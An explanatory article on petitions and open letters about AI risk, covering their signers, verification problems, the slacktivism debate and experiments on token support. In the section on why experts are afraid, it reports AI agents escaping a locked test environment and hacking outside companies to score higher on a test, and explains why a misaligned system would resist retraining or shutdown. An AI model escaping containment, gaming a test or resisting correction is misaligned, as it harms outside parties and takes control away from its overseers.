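# Petitions and public statements on AI risk, and whether signing them leads to anything

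## What the campaigns are and what is disputed about them

A mass-signature campaign tries to collect many names under one short text, which may be called a petition, an open letter, a statement or a pledge. Since March 2023, researchers, campaign groups and employees of AI companies have run several such campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. Some asked for a temporary halt to training the most powerful models, while others want a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Organisers may publish a curated list of signers they invited or vetted, usually for expertise or position, or use open signing, where anyone can add a name through a web form.

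Signing such a form takes about a minute, and much of the dispute stems from how little effort that is. Critics call it an easy substitute for real effort. Defenders reply that it recruits people and shows politicians that voters care.

### Petition, letter, statement, pledge

The Change.org petition *Stand with Nobel Laureates and ex-Military Calling to Ban AI Superintelligence* asks the United Nations, the US Congress and other governments for a ban on superintelligence until global safety standards exist, and for a summit to write a binding treaty.

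An open letter also has an addressee, but its writers argue their case at more length and expect the public to read it too. On 16 September 2026, a group of organisations wrote to John Thune and Chuck Schumer, the party leaders in the US Senate, asking for binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies, and for compulsory independent audits of AI models. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter on its website (ARI, 2026). An open letter can also be addressed to an employer. Engadget reported that more than 450 people, almost 400 of them at Google and the rest at OpenAI, had urged their own companies' leaders not to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight.

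A statement need not be addressed to anyone. Signers of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war, without asking anyone to take a specific action. The center, a research nonprofit, wanted to make such worries easier to voice and to show how many experts shared them. In a pledge, signers promise to do something themselves. Under Action Network's *The AI Pledge for Humanity*, signers with money commit to invest in a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, while the rest sign to put pressure on those who profit from AI.

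Hardly anyone keeps to these distinctions. *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026), a US congressman's press release, uses both "petition" and "letter" for one text by AI company employees. A text's wording is a better guide than its label to what its signers want, but people can still disagree about what the wording means. Signers of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence call for a "prohibition". According to The Daily Beast, one of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote that this was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

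### Why some experts are afraid

Developers train advanced AI systems on data and feedback instead of programming their behaviour line by line, and they have no reliable way to check what aims a system has picked up. A system with an aim its makers did not intend has a reason to resist correction, because retraining it or switching it off would stop it from achieving that aim. As long as people are more capable than the system, they can catch the fault and repair it. The fear is that they could not do this with a superintelligent system, and that they would permanently lose control of it, which might end in human extinction.

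A mild version of this has already happened. OpenAI revealed on 21 July 2026 that its own AI agents had broken out of a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from the US state lawmakers behind three such laws, calls reports of this kind "a warning shot". In April, however, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had reported that most AI experts in academia and industry saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species, and thought the forecasts overrated existing technology. The July breach weakens the point about existing technology, but cheating on a test falls far short of threatening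 humanity, and the argument for that threat rests mostly on reasoning about systems nobody has built.

The campaigns address their demands mainly to governments because AI companies are competing with each other. Each company has a reason to keep going whatever its rivals do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down.

### The six main campaigns

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, started the series in March 2023. Signers of its letter asked AI companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's strongest model. More than 30,000 people had signed by that September. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, signed by about 350 scientists, executives and other public figures, including the heads of OpenAI,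 Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The Future of Life Institute launched another campaign, the Statement on Superintelligence, on 22 October 2025. Its signers want the development of superintelligence prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, an institute newsletter from around the end of that month, put the total at almost 65,000. The institute's website showed 134,015 by 17 June 2026, so nearly half of the signers had joined in roughly the first ten days.

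*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, is much longer. Its 33 principles include the same prohibition on superintelligence, an off-switch for powerful systems, legal liability for developers and the protection of children from manipulative chatbots. Its endorsers include trade unions, evangelical groups, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The campaign organisation Ekō collects signatures from the public, and on 4 September 2026 its page *The Human Statement* showed 340,000 against a target of one million. That total may combine signatures to different texts, because Ekō gathers names on several pages. On *Pro Human Declaration*, visitors endorse the declaration's five headings, while on *Say No To Reckless AI* they agree to a short paragraph about AI serving humanity that doesn't mention superintelligence.

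Pacing the Frontier, a campaign launched on 28 July 2026, was signed by employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. They ask the US government to help create the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Nolan (2026) reported a day later that more than 1,200 workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had signed, and Willison (2026) gave a total of 1,324 on 2 August. These were a minority of the workforce. On the first evening, 9.8% of employees at Anthropic had signed, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory, according to a tally by Andrew Trask that used staff numbers from LinkedIn and was reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026).

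The Center for AI Safety opened the most recent of the six campaigns, Team Human, to everyone. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, presented it as a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI down. Its recruiters are YouTube creators, and its sign-up page, *#TeamHuman*, advertises their "300M+ subscribers". That figure counts anyone who follows two of the channels twice, and it doesn't measure how many people signed.

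| Campaign | Date | Demand | Who could sign | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | March 2023 | Six-month halt to training models stronger than GPT-4 | Anyone | More than 30,000 (September 2023) |
| Extinction statement | May 2023 | Make extinction risk from AI a global priority | Vetted experts and public figures | About 350 (May 2023, at release) |
| Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025 | No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support | Anyone | 134,015 (17 June 2026) |
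| Pro-Human AI Declaration | March 2026 | 33 principles on human control and company liability | Organisations and individuals; the public through Ekō | About 340,000 (4 September 2026) |
| Pacing the Frontier | July 2026 | US government help in building the means to slow AI | Employees of frontier AI companies | 1,324 (2 August 2026) |
| Team Human | Autumn 2026 | Global slowdown through international agreements | Anyone | No total on the sign-up page (4 October 2026) |

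### The charge of slacktivism

The usual insult for signing petitions and statements is "slacktivism". The word combines "slacker" and "activism" and dates from the 1990s, when it seems to have been a friendly term for small personal good deeds. The writer Evgeny Morozov gave it its current negative meaning in a 2009 post for *Foreign Policy*, where he applied it to "feel-good online activism that has zero political or social impact". His standard example was joining a Facebook group. He also worried that such easy options would draw people away from older forms of activism that had been shown to work.

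Malcolm Gladwell made the best-known version of the argument against online activism in *The New Yorker* in October 2010. He wrote that the students who held a sit-in at a segregated lunch counter in Greensboro in 1960 risked violence, and that close friendships kept them committed. Online networks, he argued, consist mostly of loose acquaintances and raise participation by requiring less of each person. He cited a Facebook page on the killings in Darfur whose well over a million members had given an average of nine cents. The activist Micah White popularized the term "clicktivism" the same year to criticize campaigning run on clicks, email lists and marketing metrics.

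The charge of slacktivism contains two separate claims, that signing achieves nothing and that it displaces effort that would have achieved something. Here, the neutral term *token support* means any act that shows support for a cause but requires almost no money, time or risk. Slacktivism is token support given without willingness to do more, and the slacktivism hypothesis is the further claim that it displaces more demanding acts.

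A little notation keeps the claims apart. Let *b* be the good that a signature does directly. Let *V* be the value of some costlier act, such as a phone call to a legislator, let *p*₀ be the chance that a person would do it without having signed, and let *p*₁ be the chance after signing. The signature is then worth

*b* + (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V*.

The futility claim is that *b* is about zero, and the displacement claim is that *p*₁ is smaller than *p*₀. Someone can hold either claim without the other. A defender who thinks that petitions recruit activists expects *p*₁ to be larger than *p*₀.

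The formula also shows a tension in the insult, because the less critics think signers would have done otherwise, the less effort they can claim signing displaces. If 2 in every 100 signers would otherwise have phoned a legislator, 1,000 signatures would prevent at most 20 calls. Displacement should worry campaigners most among people who are already committed, and perhaps also among their own staff, who could spend the hours that go into a petition on something else.

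It is hard to tell whether the campaigns have been futile, because nobody can directly observe what would have happened without them. Silicon Valley did not heed the pause letter, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) noted. But in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. McKay (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of*, was somewhat sceptical about how much his plan would slow anything. Sam Altman of OpenAI had also said that developers might have to pace themselves. Three years of letters may have helped bring the two men round, but Altman spoke after the July breach, which he said he had felt "viscerally", and the breach explains his remark at least as well.

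### What a signature can do

A signature can have an effect in three ways: it can change the person who signs, give the organiser a contact, or inform somebody who sees it. Team Human's form allows for all three. It asks for an email address and a postal code, the page links to a list of further actions, and the organisers promise to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

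Psychologists have described two opposite effects that a small good deed may have on the person who does it. In moral licensing, people feel free to do less good after having done some. In the consistency effect, people do more for a cause because they have already acted for it. As far as the signer's own psychology is concerned, whether *p*₁ falls or rises after a petition depends on which effect is stronger.

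Whether signing leads to anything may depend more on the organiser than on the signer's state of mind. Organisers can use a petition to collect contact details for later requests, which is called list building. Ekō, for example, notifies people who fill in its forms that they will hear about "this and similar campaigns". The value of such a list depends on the conversion rate, the share of people at one level of involvement who go on to a more demanding one.

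An observer, such as a member of Congress, sees only the names or the total number of signatures. Signal value is how much seeing them should change the observer's mind. An act is most informative when it is a costly signal, meaning that it requires a sacrifice people who did not mean it would be unlikely to make. An employee who publicly asks for the means to slow down their own industry may be making such a sacrifice, whereas a stranger who fills in a web form gives up almost nothing. The observer also can't tell from the form why people signed. Two of the creators who promote Team Human signed a text about losing control of AI, but one says she signed to protect the environment and the other to fight misinformation.

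A campaign is futile only if it fails in all three ways. A petition that no politician reads can still find volunteers, and a list of about 350 well-known signatories may influence a minister even though it is too short to be much use as a mailing list.

### Why people sign when they can do little else

Most people who worry about AI cannot do safety research, do not work at an AI company and have no say over a treaty. Signing a petition or statement is one of the few things they can do. Two concepts from psychology help explain the appeal. Self-efficacy, which Albert Bandura introduced in 1977, is a person's belief that they can carry out an action. Response efficacy is the belief that the action would help. A person can have one belief without the other. Almost everyone is sure they can fill in a form, but many doubt that doing so matters.

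In a model of health warnings that Kim Witte published in 1992, people who feel threatened and believe in a remedy act against the danger. Those who feel threatened but see no remedy tend to manage their fear instead, by denying the danger or avoiding the subject. Witte had health risks such as AIDS in mind, so applying the model to AI is an inference. If it does apply, a warning about human extinction may well drive people away when it gives them nothing to do, and a petition gives them something to do. Signing might also relieve their fear enough that they feel the matter is settled.

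Organisers appear to understand that they have trouble persuading people that the remedy will work. Team Human tells visitors that their voice can "compel governments to act", and cites the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, the agreement that saved the ozone layer and the end of smallpox. These precedents give good reason to think that governments can cooperate against a common danger once they decide to, but very little reason to think that signatures help them decide.

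## Expert lists, open lists and the checking of names

AI campaigns have often combined a curated list with open signing. They send invitations first because well-known signers bring press coverage, which brings the public to the form. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that the Future of Life Institute began asking hundreds of researchers and people in industry to sign its pause letter weeks before publication.

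An invited signer usually replies from an address the organiser already knows, so checking that name takes very little effort. A stranger's entry in a web form is harder to check. The usual test is an automatic email with a link to click, which proves that whoever typed the name can read mail at the address they gave, but not that they are the person named. To confirm that a professor signed, for example, staff have to write to her or find a public statement in which she says she did. The Future of Life Institute describes both levels of checking on its website. Every name it publishes has to pass an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a staff review. The institute calls signers "verified" only if staff have contacted them directly or they have announced their signature online.

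If a petition's website displays each entry at once and staff delete the bad ones as they notice them, a false name may be up for only an hour, but that is long enough for someone to take a screenshot. Checking every entry before it appears prevents this, but the list then grows in jumps and the total lags behind the real number. Organisers also choose the order of names, usually with famous people at the top, and decide what to print beside each one. Removal depends largely on the people affected. The web page for the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), gives an email address for people listed in error, but this helps only those who have found out they are listed.

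### False names on the pause letter

The pause letter, about 600 words long, is dated 22 March 2023 but became public on the 28th. Its signers wanted AI companies to use the six-month pause to write shared safety rules with outside experts, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop quickly. They also asked for new regulators, watermarks on AI-generated material and legal liability for harm.

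Some of the people on the early list had never signed. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* named Sam Altman, China's president Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* also named Bill Gates and the rapper Ja Rule.

The fake signatures were easy to find. Altman's name stood out because he seemed to be asking his own company to stop work, and Perrigo (2023) noted in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* that it appeared briefly and then vanished. LeCun said on Twitter that he did not support the letter. When Gorrell emailed the institute about Altman and Gates, its board secretary, Anthony Aguirre, replied that both signatures were fake and that staff had removed them and tightened their vetting.

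In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), staff said the trouble arose because someone shared the letter on social media while it was still under embargo, and malicious visitors added names before the institute was ready. The leak can't be the whole explanation, because Gorrell reported that Altman's name came back after the embargo had ended, despite the tighter vetting, and that Ja Rule's name apparently appeared at the top of the list the day after Aguirre's reply.

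The institute then stopped displaying new names while staff caught up, though it kept collecting signatures. It confirmed the signatures at the top of the list directly with the people named. By 31 March it was promising that every name at the top was genuine, but the promise did not cover the thousands of names further down.

By then the false names had cast doubt on the real ones. Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell that they were shocked by some of the names or didn't trust the list at all, and Perrigo warned that *TIME* couldn't verify every signature. Elon Musk had signed, but Gorrell relied on a Reuters reporter to confirm it, and the institute's president, Max Tegmark, vouched for the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's signature.

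Other researchers were linked to the campaign because the letter cited their work. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023) reported that four experts were concerned about how the letter used their research. Emily Bender, a linguist who co-wrote the first paper the letter cites, objected that her research was about the harms of existing language models, not about AI becoming too powerful. Tegmark answered that citing someone only means claiming their support for that one sentence. Scholars do use citations that way, but when a text's influence comes from the names attached to it, readers may easily mistake a citation for an endorsement.

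Even the size of the list is uncertain. On 31 March Reuters reported more than 1,800 signatures, while Akhil (2023), in *Pause Giant AI Experiments!*, the Future of Life Institute's newsletter of the same day, reported over 30,000. Reuters had probably counted the names on display, and the institute the forms it had received. Struckman and Kupiec put the total above 50,000 less than two months after the letter's date, but that September the institute's *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* still gave it as 30,000 or more. A copy of the institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* page saved in February 2026 shows 33,705 signatures, and a later copy shows 31,810. The page doesn't explain the drop of nearly 1,900, which could be due to withdrawals or a new search for duplicates.

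### One sentence and a vetted list

The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, released two months after the pause letter, was much harder to sign under a false name. Staff confirmed each signer by email or through personal contact, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). A small team can check about 350 names this way in a few days. Altman and Gates, whose names strangers had put on the pause letter, both signed the extinction statement themselves.

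The center prints each signer's job title beside the name, with one of two labels, "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, come first, followed by the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Of these three executives, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei are labeled scientists and Altman a notable figure. The labels are accurate, since Hassabis and Amodei have done research, but they make the list look more academic than sorting people by employer would.

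The press release also mentions that no leaders from Meta had signed. A missing name means very little on an open list of 30,000, because most people never saw the form. If the list is short and by invitation, it may mean that someone refused, but readers can rarely be sure because organisers seldom publish the names of the people they asked.

### From 800 public figures to 134,015 signers

The Future of Life Institute went back to combining famous names with open signing for the Statement on Superintelligence. When the statement launched in October 2025, more than 800 public figures had already signed, and the public could sign the same day.

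The call for a prohibition had an unusually mixed set of supporters. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Steve Bannon and the right-wing broadcaster Glenn Beck alongside the Democrat Susan Rice. It also lists a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders, the Pope's adviser on AI, a former president of Ireland, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The document is a copy of the launch announcement, and the institute's website dates this copy to the following March. The institute's newsletter added seven former members of Congress from both parties and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Center for AI Safety called the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had all signed the 2023 sentence,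 were not among the launch signers.

The supporters had very different reasons. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called building superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and unnecessary. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and feeds people junk. The blogger thezvi wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he had signed because superintelligence might kill everyone. The list is good evidence that opposition crosses party lines, but weaker evidence that the signers share a fear of extinction, which the text above the statement lists as one of several dangers.

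The description beside a name can also be wrong, even if the person did sign. The launch announcement counts Beatrice Fihn among the Nobel laureates, but the 2017 Peace Prize went to the campaign against nuclear weapons that she led, not to her.

The count rose quickly at first. The institute reported more than 15,000 signatures on the evening of the launch, and the Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000 within days, shortly before the newsletter's total of almost 65,000. The campaign's own site, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, has also shown 71,390, including 5,000 from the same petition on Ekō's website. On a discussion forum, plex (2025), in *Statement on Superintelligence*, had noticed on the first day that Ekō's form seemed to involve less checking and to protect privacy better, and wondered whether its signatures went into the total.

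The campaign site's figure of 71,390 is probably just older than the 134,015 on the institute's main website, since it would fit a date shortly after the newsletter. It is unclear whether the main website's counter still runs, because the institute does not date the number and shows the same 134,015 on more than one page. It is safest to read it as the total reached by June 2026, not as a live count.

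| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Statement on Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About 600 words | 22 words | 30 words |
| How people got on | Invitation or web form | Vetting by the organiser | Invitation or web form, including Ekō's |
| Checking | Weak at launch, then direct contact for the top names | Email confirmation or personal contact for everyone | Apparently lighter through Ekō than on the institute's site |
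| Signers | 31,810 on the latest copy of the page | About 350 at release | 134,015 by June 2026 |

### Joke names on other lists

A campaign outside AI shows how much damage a few invalid signatures can do. In November 2019 the ecologist William Ripple and colleagues published a warning of a climate emergency in the journal *BioScience*, with more than 11,000 scientists from 153 countries as signatories. The list included Mickey Mouse and Albus Dumbledore, the headmaster in the Harry Potter books. The organisers removed a few dozen invalid entries, well under 1% of the list, but newspapers had already reported the fake names, and people who disliked the warning could talk about those instead of emissions.

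False names harm a list's credibility out of proportion to their number, because a hostile reader can search for joke names and needs only one to discredit the list. A list without joke names may still have been poorly checked, since plausible false names are much harder to catch.

The Great Barrington Declaration of October 2020, by three professors of medicine and epidemiology, argued that people at low risk from Covid-19 should resume normal life while society protected the vulnerable. It had a more serious weakness, because anyone could sign online and signers declared for themselves whether they were scientists, medical practitioners or ordinary citizens. Sky News found the names Dr Johnny Bananas and Dr Person Fakename among the supposed experts, along with 18 homeopaths and more than 100 therapists in fields such as massage and hypnotherapy. Jay Bhattacharya, one of the three professors,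 replied that they didn't have the resources to check every signature.

The homeopaths were presumably real people who had signed, so an email link would not have caught them. They mattered because the organisers advertised separate totals for scientists and doctors, and those totals were why anyone would take notice. Organisers can tolerate a few false entries if they claim only that many people agree, but to claim that many experts agree, they have to check expertise as well as identity.

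Checking 134,015 signatures by hand, at one minute per name, would take about 2,230 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Large campaigns therefore check the famous names by hand and leave most of the others to software, which is a reasonable compromise as long as they tell readers which names were checked by hand.

### What signers of the pause letter believed

Even a perfect identity check doesn't show what a signer meant by signing. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signers of the pause letter about this in the spring of 2023 for a course paper. They wrote to the first hundred signers whose email addresses they could find, and to nearly every early signer connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, a response rate of 26%. They spoke to 21 people and offered online forms to signers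 who had no time to talk. On the forms, signers could rate from 1 to 5 how well the letter reflected their own thoughts, and whether a moratorium was necessary and would happen.

Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the catastrophe that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in Johannesburg, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, but that on average this one matched what he believed.

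People signed the letter because they wanted to be heard. All the signatories who responded thought companies were developing AI too fast. Some hoped the letter would give a cautious company an excuse to slow down, when doing so would otherwise probably mean losing ground to competitors. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was trying to reach regulators, and said that a thousand signatures would change nothing by themselves. Others wanted the public to pay attention. Many were more worried about misinformation, lost jobs or the power of a few companies than about extinction.

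The way the institute produced the letter helps explain this. Its staff wrote the text in consultation with experts, including Bengio and Stuart Russell, and with the heads of several AI nonprofits. Everyone else first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. They couldn't remove a sentence they disliked, so they had to either sign the whole letter or decline.

The sample is small and unrepresentative. About three-quarters of the emails led to nothing, the students deliberately approached extra people from MIT, and signers with mixed feelings may have been keener than others to explain themselves. The respondents were also mostly specialists from the top of the list, so their answers can't be generalized to the tens of thousands who signed later through the web form. Even so, the sample is enough to show that some people sign letters they partly reject, and some signers expressed their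 disagreement publicly. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, tweeted that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea, as Vice reported. The institute acknowledged in its FAQs that not all signers agreed with it completely.

### A short text or a demand someone can act on

Suppose people sign only if they accept every demand in a text, and each demand puts off a tenth of those still willing. One demand would leave 90% of possible signers, ten would leave about 35% (0.9¹⁰), and the 33 principles of the Pro-Human AI Declaration would leave about 3%. Under this rule, long texts lose most of their possible signers, but each signature shows support for every demand.

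Rosman and Vardi followed a looser rule and signed because they liked the general direction, whatever they thought of the details. If many people do this, an organiser loses fewer names by adding demands than the calculation suggests, but a signature is then weak evidence that the signer supports any particular demand. A politician could fairly conclude from the pause letter that many AI researchers were alarmed, but not that they all wanted a six-month pause.

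A very short text avoids the problem by giving people little to object to. Altman and Hinton both signed the Center for AI Safety's sentence without having to change their minds about a pause. Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking technical detail about where a pause was needed, though the sentence he then signed was hardly more detailed, as Fortune (2023) observed. Hinton, whose name is now first under the sentence, had thought that a pause made no sense because the research would simply happen in China, according to another Fortune report (2023).

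However, the sentence doesn't commit anyone to a policy. A government could make extinction risk "a global priority" by funding more research or by closing data centres, and a signer could support one of these and strongly oppose the other. A precise demand gives officials something to accept or refuse, but it also gives critics something to attack. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, told the *Financial Times* that the pause was "not plausibly implementable". A precise demand can also fail in public, as the institute's did when its six months ran out and no pause had happened.

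The pause letter covered systems "more powerful than GPT-4" but did not define power. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work the letter cites, complained that this was unclear. The institute answered in its FAQs that a pause could apply to any training run above a certain amount of computation, but it did not specify the amount.

In 2025 the institute tried to combine the two approaches. "Prohibition" is a much stronger word than "priority", and this time Hinton signed a text that asked for something definite. But the conditions for lifting the ban are vague, because the statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a broad consensus or who would measure public support. The definition of the AI to be banned also varies slightly. The text above the statement describes AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the launch announcement uses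 "most", so a system could meet one definition and not the other.

According to the Center for AI Safety, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and others objected that the signers had given no details of how a prohibition would work and that enforcing one would be very difficult. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus gives people a reason to work out the details. This is a convincing defence of the short text, since hardly anyone drafts a treaty for a goal that nobody supports, and researchers have since written about what such a prohibition might involve in practice. But it also means that campaigners can cite the signatures only as support for the goal, not for a particular treaty that the signers never saw.

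### What experts and the public each add

Experts can offer knowledge the public doesn't have. Whether engineers could keep control of a superintelligent system is partly a technical question, and 100,000 worried citizens can't answer it any better than ten can. An expert list still shows only one side of a dispute, because nobody collects the names of those who decline to sign. When the pause letter came out, other experts, such as Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, argued that it exaggerated what AI could do and would make present harms harder to tackle.

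Critics can also ask what the experts stand to gain. Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, as Vice noted, and he had registered his own AI company less than two weeks before the date on the pause letter. A rival with a new company would benefit if everyone ahead of him stopped for six months. The heads of AI companies who signed the extinction statement may have had a different motive, since warning that their product might end the world also advertises how powerful it is. In its report on the 2025 statement, The Decoder noted that some people in the field regard such warnings as exaggerated or even strategic. A list of names can't disprove this kind of suspicion, which also applies to the 2026 letter by AI company employees, whose signers included senior executives, as Nolan reported. It is much less plausible for academics with no product to sell, or for Hinton,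 who left Google to speak freely.

Open signing counters the complaint that a small elite is speaking for everyone. Because signers choose themselves, an open list can't show what the whole public thinks, but it can show that opposition exists well beyond laboratories and universities. Actors and royals mainly contribute publicity, since they have no special knowledge of AI and each adds only one signature.

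The Statement on Superintelligence sets two conditions that need different kinds of evidence. People who know the field have to judge whether there is scientific consensus that superintelligence would be safe, while public acceptance depends on everyone else. The institute's counter combines the two groups, so its total of 134,015 doesn't show how many signers have ever worked on AI. A separate total for researchers would be more informative, provided that staff checked each researcher's credentials. The Great Barrington organisers let signers choose their own category.

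## Experiments on whether a small act of support reduces later effort

Researchers have run experiments on whether a small act of support makes people more or less likely to take a more demanding step (whether *p*₁ is above or below *p*₀, in the earlier notation). These experiments have covered gun policy, environmental protection, domestic violence and blood donation. Nobody appears to have published one on AI risk, so the results apply to AI campaigns only by analogy.

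### Reasons to expect more effort, or less

In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published an experiment in which they asked homeowners in California to put a large, ugly sign reading "Drive Carefully" on their front lawns. About 17% agreed when this was the first request. Two weeks earlier, a different visitor had asked some homeowners to display a tiny sign about safe driving, and 76% of that group accepted the big one. Visitors had asked others to sign a petition, either for safe driving or for keeping California beautiful, and nearly half of them accepted the big sign too. Psychologists call making a small request before a larger one the foot-in-the-door technique.

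The usual explanation is the consistency effect. After helping once, people come to see themselves as helpful, or feel uncomfortable refusing a request that fits what they have just done. According to *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* (Moussaoui, Blondé and colleagues, 2022), a first act commits people only if they feel free to refuse it and have no outside reason to go along. An online petition easily meets both conditions.

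Moral licensing leads to the opposite prediction. *Does Slacktivism Hurt Activism?* (Lee and Hsieh, 2013) describes two versions of it. People may treat good deeds like deposits in a bank account, which they can draw on later when they would rather not help. Or a good deed may convince them that they are good people, so one lapse doesn't count against them. In the first version, people know they are slacking and feel entitled to, while in the second they may not notice. In the reverse effect, moral cleansing, people who have behaved badly make up for it by doing more good.

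Effort could also fall because the small act gave people what they wanted. Someone who signed to look good or to help a group may feel that they have done so. Schumann and Klein (2015), in *Substitute or stepping stone?*, reason that an unmet need drives people to act, and that people who have met the need rest until it returns. If that is right, the drop in effort should be temporary, and a campaign that sends its next request a month later may never notice it.

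Experimenters can try to tell these explanations apart by changing the circumstances. If people sign to look good, their later effort should depend on whether anyone is watching. If they sign to help a group, it should depend on whether they think the signature helped. The desire to be consistent should be strongest when the next request concerns the same cause, because refusing would look hypocritical.

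### A gun petition followed by a request for money

Lee and Hsieh ran the experiment that most resembles an online campaign. After a gunman killed 12 people at a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, in July 2012, Americans soon opened rival petitions on We the People, the White House's petition website, for and against a ban on assault rifles. Lee and Hsieh recruited 932 US residents through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs, and analysed 759 of them after discarding careless answers. Everyone registered on We the People and read the petition that matched their view of gun control. Lee and Hsieh then randomly assigned people either to receive a link to the petition and an invitation to sign it, or to a control group that received neither. The analysis included 230 people in the control group and 529 who were invited to sign, of whom 329 did.

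Participants also had a one-in-ten chance of winning a $5 bonus, and they chose in advance how much of it to give away. Half could give to a charity related to the petition, which was the National Rifle Association for supporters of gun rights and the Brady Campaign for supporters of gun control. The other half could give to a charity that promotes reading.

Among people who could give to the related charity, 63% of signers gave something, compared with 46% of the control group. This is not a fair test of a consistency effect, because signers chose to sign and probably cared more about guns to begin with than the average person in the control group, which also included people who would have declined. After Lee and Hsieh adjusted for age, education, past donations, the strength of people's views on guns and a few other things, signers' odds of donating were still 1.9 times those of the control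 group. But they could adjust only for what they had measured, and they measured people's liking for the charity after the donation, so donating may have affected the answers.

A fair comparison sets everyone invited to sign, whether or not they did, against the control group, because random assignment made the two groups similar. Lee and Hsieh make this comparison once, finding that an invitation raised the average donation across both charities from $0.98 to $1.25. For the related charity alone, by the counts in their paper, 147 of 266 invited people gave something (55%), compared with 53 of 114 in the control group (46%). That gap of about nine percentage points is little more than half the headline gap, and with so few people, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 20.

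The two comparisons are connected. Let *s* be the share of invited people who sign, and let *d* be the change that an invitation causes in people who decline it. The invitation then changes the donation rate of the whole group by

*s* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) + (1 − *s*) × *d*,

where *p*₁ and *p*₀ are averages for the people who sign when someone asks them. In this case *s* was 0.64. If declining had no effect on people, signing must have raised the donation rate among signers by about 14 points (8.8 ÷ 0.64).

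But declining to sign may well affect giving. Among people who gave to the reading charity, those who had turned down the petition gave an average of $2.58, compared with $1.99 in the control group. Lee and Hsieh think that the decliners felt guilty and made up for it, as moral cleansing predicts. This evidence is weak because people again sorted themselves into groups, but it is enough to make the 14-point figure doubtful. An organiser deciding whether to launch a petition doesn't need that figure, because organisers control only whom they ask, and the nine-point gap (if it is real) already includes the people who decline.

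The later act in this experiment also involved very little money, since a one-in-ten chance of $5 is worth 50 cents on average. Lee and Hsieh suggest that licensing might appear only when the second act requires a larger sacrifice. Signers were more likely than the control group to say they would sign other petitions and write to the government. They were no more likely to say they would protest, volunteer or do any of the other six activities on the list.

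The other main experiments randomized different factors, and each supports a firm causal conclusion only about the factors it randomized.

| Small act | What chance decided | What researchers measured afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a gun petition (2013) | Who received an invitation to sign | Donations from a possible bonus |
| Taking a pin or other token (2014) | Whether people showed support publicly, privately or not at all | Donations and volunteering |
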